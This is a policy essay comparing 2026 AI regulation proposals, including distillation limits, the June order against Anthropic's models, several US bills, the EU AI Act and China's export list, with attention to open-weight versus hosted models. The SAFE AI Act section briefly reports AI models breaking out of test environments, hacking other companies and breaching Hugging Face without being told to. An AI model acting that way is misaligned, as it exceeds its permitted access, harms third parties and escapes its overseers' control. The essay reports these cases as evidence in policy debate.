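Limits on distillation would slow Chinese developers without banning anyone from using a model. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The accusation imposes no restrictions. Distillation is a common technique and is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Axios reported that senior officials had become more vocal about the practice and might act against it.

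Officials have yet to establish how much a crackdown would achieve. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one unnamed American official called distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A ban that worked would widen the gap considerably if the official is right, but less if the other two are, because Chinese developers would make up much of the difference in other ways.

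A general ban on distillation also has no threshold, so it would cover a small model that learns to summarise emails from a larger one as well as a model that learns to attack networks. If a hosted provider's safeguards work, its model won't give a distiller attack instructions. Any dangerous ability a rival gains through distillation therefore comes either from failed safeguards or from general skill at coding and reasoning, and restricting the transfer of general skill also restricts competition.

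If a crackdown stretched local models' half-year lag in hacking by two months, defenders would have two more months to prepare for each new ability, which may be worth having. But hosted providers would also have two more months without a cheap rival in harmless work, and a legislator should count that as a harm to customers.

Providers already have a milder tool than a legal ban on distillation, since they can see who uses their models and close suspicious accounts. An account that sends millions of varied questions at all hours is probably collecting training data. Distillers can spread the work over thousands of accounts, which is a fair reason for providers to share information about them. Sharing it needs some legal protection from antitrust claims, and the Manhattan Institute's proposal would make labs publish open-weight models in return for that protection. A ban would mostly bind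 American start-ups and universities, while a company in China could carry on through intermediaries.

Amodei's main reason for a crackdown was that it would stop an authoritarian government from getting better models than its chips allow. By that reasoning, a measure should target companies that supply such a government, and officials should show that the targeted companies do so. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, so the two governments look unlikely to agree soon.

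### The June order against Anthropic

The strictest American restriction of 2026 fell on a hosted provider. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security staff at allied organisations. The next day, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, the company said the government would let selected large American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide by 1 July.

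The order named hacking as the threat, but officials published no threshold, and Anthropic replied that other companies' models could already do what worried officials. Nationality was a poor stand-in for danger, since an American criminal could have kept his account while a German engineer defending a hospital would have lost hers. Chatham House, a London think tank, adds that the EU negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, got an offer in early June and lost it within days.

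The government could have started with the milder measure it adopted two weeks later. Mythos 5 went to selected users, and Fable 5, which Anthropic says has stronger safeguards, went to everyone. Independent reviewers had no role in either decision. The order had no expiry date, but it lasted only 18 days, partly because Anthropic's customers and America's allies noticed at once.

Chatham House says the government's changes of direction are bad for investors and for cooperation on safety. It also argues that limits on foreign access don't prepare the United States for a cross-border crisis. The administration could answer that it acted quickly on a serious warning and quickly corrected itself.

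That answer works only for a hosted model. When the government ordered Anthropic to stop, Anthropic could stop, and when the government changed its mind, customers got the models back. If Anthropic had published the weights on 11 June, the order would have achieved almost nothing the next day. A government that wants any say over open-weight models has to test them before release, whereas it can watch a hosted model in use and step in later.

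### The White House framework

The White House's August framework takes the opposite approach. It invites developers to submit hosted models for testing before release but leaves out open models. According to Axios, the unpublished text says that nothing in it should restrict open models once they are released. The framework follows an executive order of 2 June that asked companies to submit models 30 days before release. Chatham House reports that an earlier version asked for 90 days and that lobbying shortened the period.

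The framework places no duties on open-weight developers, so it can hardly be a way to shut them out. Hosted developers face the possible delay, but they also get the government's apparent approval.

Hoefer defended the exemption by telling Axios that a scheme based on goodwill "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He is right that Moonshot wouldn't volunteer its weights to the NSA. But that means the exemption matters mainly for American developers such as Amazon, which would probably have cooperated and whose weights can't be recalled once released either.

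Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, said the exemption could give Chinese companies a boost that the administration probably doesn't want. MacCarthy would extend the review to open models, and he rejects the common objection that testing them is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. Testers can meet that objection by removing the safeguards before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

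The framework is also becoming less voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They describe the administration's approach as a licensing system in all but name. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and whether the Force holds the company to the same deadline will be an early sign of how it treats open weights.

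### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill is unusually specific about when the government could block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

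Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that the numbers in the draft let technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. But any threshold for severe harm implies a number, and Anthropic didn't invent this one. California's frontier AI law uses very similar language, and so did a bipartisan House draft in June. The House draft used the number to determine which risks a company must describe and manage, while Anthropic's uses it as the minimum for stopping a release.

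The trigger depends on the size of the harm but is vague about its probability. Suppose one model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $900 million of damage and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1.1 billion. The expected damage is $90 million for the first and $1.1 million for the second, yet only the second could meet the trigger. A court might well refuse to call a 0.1 per cent chance a foreseeable and imminent risk, and then the government could block neither model.

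The word "imminent" is a particular problem for published weights, because the damage may come months later, after a skilled group has stripped out the safeguards and posted the result. On the day of release, the developer could truthfully say that no attack was imminent, and by the time an attack was imminent, a court order would come too late.

The procedure is also slow. Evaluators who find such a risk have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. If the weights were already public and people downloaded them at the same rate as gpt-oss, there would be about 300,000 downloads in that time, though many might be repeats. The department must then ask a federal court to block the model. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and must weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the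 public (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That is a serious omission. But the rest of the procedure resembles the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship. A university that wanted to publish a harmless model would be better protected under this draft than under a licensing office.

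The arrangements for evaluators fare worse. Laboratories can pay their own evaluators, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result, and the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the same reason to please their clients.

The trigger doesn't single out open weights, and the draft makes it hard to block any model, so it gives Anthropic little protection against cheap open-weight rivals. It mainly protects Anthropic from the government, which is understandable after June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company fears rules against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. The draft would also override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and would stop state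 courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could tighten it. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a federal law that overrides state laws should at least be able to evolve. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

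An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents sensible policies that the company had been promoting since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### The FRONTIER Act

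Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan said the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos persuaded her to support a bill. The two introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

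The June draft put its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These companies would have to publish a safety framework, explain how they judge catastrophic risk, and protect any weights they keep private. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a broader category with a financial threshold of $50 million. The money of a developer's affiliates counts toward that threshold, so a large company couldn't avoid it by releasing a model through a small subsidiary.

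The draft's revenue thresholds would have spared most open-weight developers, so the draft would not have entrenched the large laboratories. But it would have put lighter duties on a developer that gave away a very capable model than on a large company selling a weaker one. A threshold based on tested ability would avoid this.

The draft also defines "material modification" and "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. Such definitions can decide whether someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model takes on a developer's duties. A student who adapts a model to medical notes should not, but a company that trains one to write attack code probably should.

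The July bill sorts developers into tiers, and those in a higher tier must also meet the duties of every tier below it. Each violation can cost up to $1 million per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026)). At that rate, a violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, which is a little over half a per cent of Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue but 73 per cent of the revenue of a company just above the June draft's line. The figure is a maximum, so a judge could impose less, but a small developer's lawyers would advise it to plan for the full amount.

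Independent review is the bill's strongest part. Private auditors called independent verification organisations would check the developers. Unlike the evaluators in Anthropic's draft, these auditors would need a licence and would have to meet standards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on whether they were still independent of the AI industry. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophe is imminent. As with Anthropic's draft, that power would help with a hosted model but could come too late for a model whose weights have been published.

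Safety groups disliked the June draft because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former congressman, called this a "generational mistake". Obernolte argued that the country needed one clear federal framework, and the Institute for Law & AI wanted Congress to improve the draft instead of abandoning it. The three-year expiry date applied to the wrong provision, because it would have ended the limit on the states but not the thresholds for developers.

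*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version, released in November, sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. The revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that improve themselves. It is the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress and has no binding federal safety standards. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new version.

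### The SAFE AI Act

The most demanding of the three bills is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November and the text of a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

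Critics say such powers amount to requiring a licence to publish. Strictly speaking, that better describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which requires government approval before a developer may release an advanced model. Under the SAFE draft, the developer has to meet the standards and the Secretary may step in. In practice the difference could be small, because few companies would publish weights while on-site evaluators were still objecting.

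What the standards would require matters most, because a duty to monitor users would exclude every open-weight model. The sponsors could settle this by specifying in the bill that the standards limit how much damage a model could do with its safeguards removed, measured against the best public model.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The breach of Hugging Face in July is an example, since nobody at OpenAI told its models to break in. This is narrower than liability for everything criminals do with a model. It wouldn't cover a phishing email, for instance, because the thief intended the model to write it. Liability would still weigh more on publishers than on hosted providers, because publishers can't correct every copy.

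Suppose a fault leads a model to do $1 million of damage a month, and its developer finds a fix after one month. A hosted provider corrects the model for everyone and owes $1 million. A developer of open weights publishes a corrected version, but users responsible for half the damage keep the old one, so the developer owes $6.5 million by the end of the year. Ending a developer's liability for copies that users failed to update within, say, 60 days of the fix would remove most of the difference and give users a reason to update.

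In other respects the bill is harder on hosted providers than on publishers. Its tests apply to models used only inside a company, and the largest laboratories keep their strongest models internal. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Those limits would affect the leading developers first and leave Chinese open-weight developers free to catch up, so the charge of entrenchment doesn't apply to this part of the bill.

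Government evaluators don't depend on the companies for fees, but they would depend on the administration, which dismissed a new head of CAISI after four days. Eight resident evaluators at each of ten companies would also cost $20 million a year if each evaluator cost $250,000, which is more than CAISI's whole budget.

Most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Open-weight models are about six and a half months behind in hacking, so they could catch up nearly three times in that period. A long wait is reasonable for building a corps of evaluators, but much less so for requiring developers to test a model before publishing its weights, which some already do voluntarily.

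Jacobs argues for the bill on the grounds that no industry "gets to police itself", and she cites models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Those models ran on their developers' own systems, so her evidence supports the rules on hosted and internal models better than it supports any limit on open weights. She promises targeted emergency powers and protection for stronger state laws, and Maloy says companies should show that "they've done their homework".

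Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still asking for comments, and the text remains a discussion draft. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws, according to Stan. None of the three newer bills overrides stronger state laws.

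State legislators have so far passed milder laws than these. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills have failed, while modest ones that match what the industry already does have become law. Even these modest laws can favour the largest laboratories, because they copy those laboratories' practices.

### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open-source models. Under Article 53, a developer that publishes weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to keep technical documents for regulators or prepare them for companies that build on its model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

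The largest open-weight models may well be over that line. Many big models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If a model the size of Kimi K3 used one weight in 20 and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, training would take 6 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer would then have to meet the same requirements for evaluations, incident reports and security as OpenAI.

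This is close to equal treatment. The law is more lenient towards open models below the threshold, and above it open and closed models have the same duties. The threshold is crude, but a developer whose model exceeds it can argue to the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Crossing the threshold brings duties to test and report, not an automatic ban. Under the recitals, which explain the legislators' reasoning, developers should notify the Commission before releasing such a model openly, because compliance is harder to secure afterwards.

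Enforcement is weaker for open weights. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but recalling published weights would only end official downloads. A developer can also refuse European users, as Meta did with its Llama 4 models, released in 2025. Their licence gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the models. This prevented European businesses that respected the licence from building on them, but criminals in Europe could still download the files.

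The Act has no expiry date, though the Commission must review it periodically. An independent scientific panel can warn about particular models, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate them. The duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later.

### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported. Technology already published in papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licences. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to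 the newsletter ChinaTalk.

The exemption for public technology applies the logic of marginal risk, since a licence can't keep an already published model in the country. The licence would mainly control new releases. If Moonshot wanted to publish a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro that the list covered, even a simplified licence would give officials a chance to stop it. How often officials blocked releases would matter more than anything in the text.

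This proposal treats hosted access more leniently. A Chinese company could sell a restricted model to a German customer through an app, but might need a licence to install the same unpublished model on a German server. One reason for the distinction is that the company can monitor an app's users. The distinction would also keep revenue and customer data with Chinese providers.

The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Webster, writing before the draft appeared, thought Beijing had good commercial reasons to allow open releases. These releases bring Chinese start-ups attention and investment, undercut expensive American models, and help companies that have too few chips to serve many users while training their next model. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, because the state already monitors the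 internet closely, but thought that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

An exporter also can't easily tell whether the list protects against misuse or serves as a bargaining tool against American chip controls. Publishing a threshold for hacking ability and applying the same test to hosted exports would make the safety claim easier to believe.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal and status | Threat and evidence of added risk | Threshold | Treatment of hosted models | Reach | Milder measure | Independent review | Expiry |
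|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against Chinese models (no formal ban; pressure continues) | Some evidence of flaws; little that a ban would reduce attacks | Country of origin | American hosted models escape | Law-abiding businesses, few attackers | Security tests for any hosted model | None | None for informal pressure |
| Distillation limits (accusations, company terms) | Military rivalry; experts dispute the effect on the gap | None | Protects hosted providers | Weak in China | Closing suspicious accounts | None | None |
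| June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (withdrawn) | Hacking; Anthropic disputed the added risk | None published | Hit one hosted provider | Immediate, but shut out defenders | Access for selected users, adopted later | None | No date; lasted 18 days |
| White House framework (in force, voluntary) | Hacking; secret tests | Classified | Covers only hosted models | Invited companies | Already mild | Government testers | Officials can change it |
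| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | Biological, cyber and loss of control; a court must agree | Over $1 billion, or over 50 killed or badly hurt | Same trigger | Too slow for published weights | Judge weighs harm of blocking | Laboratories pay; evaluators certify themselves | Only Congress can update it |
| FRONTIER Act (revised in November) | Catastrophes, including self-improving AI | Tiers; the June draft used revenue | Broadly the same | Mainly large developers | Audits before emergency orders | Licensed auditors, yearly check on independence | June draft limited only the override of state law |
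| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Severe danger; main examples come from hosted models | Federal standards, still to come | Also covers internal use | Strong on companies in America, weak on released copies | Tests against set standards | Government evaluators | Most duties start after 18 months |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Systemic risk, presumed from size | 10²⁵ operations | Same duties above the line | Developers can avoid Europe | Testing and reporting duties | Scientific panel and outside experts | No date; periodic review |
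| China's export list (draft) | Misuse, in general terms | Listed technologies | Hosted access stays free | Strong on Chinese developers | Simplified licences | Government officials | Interim registration until a final list |
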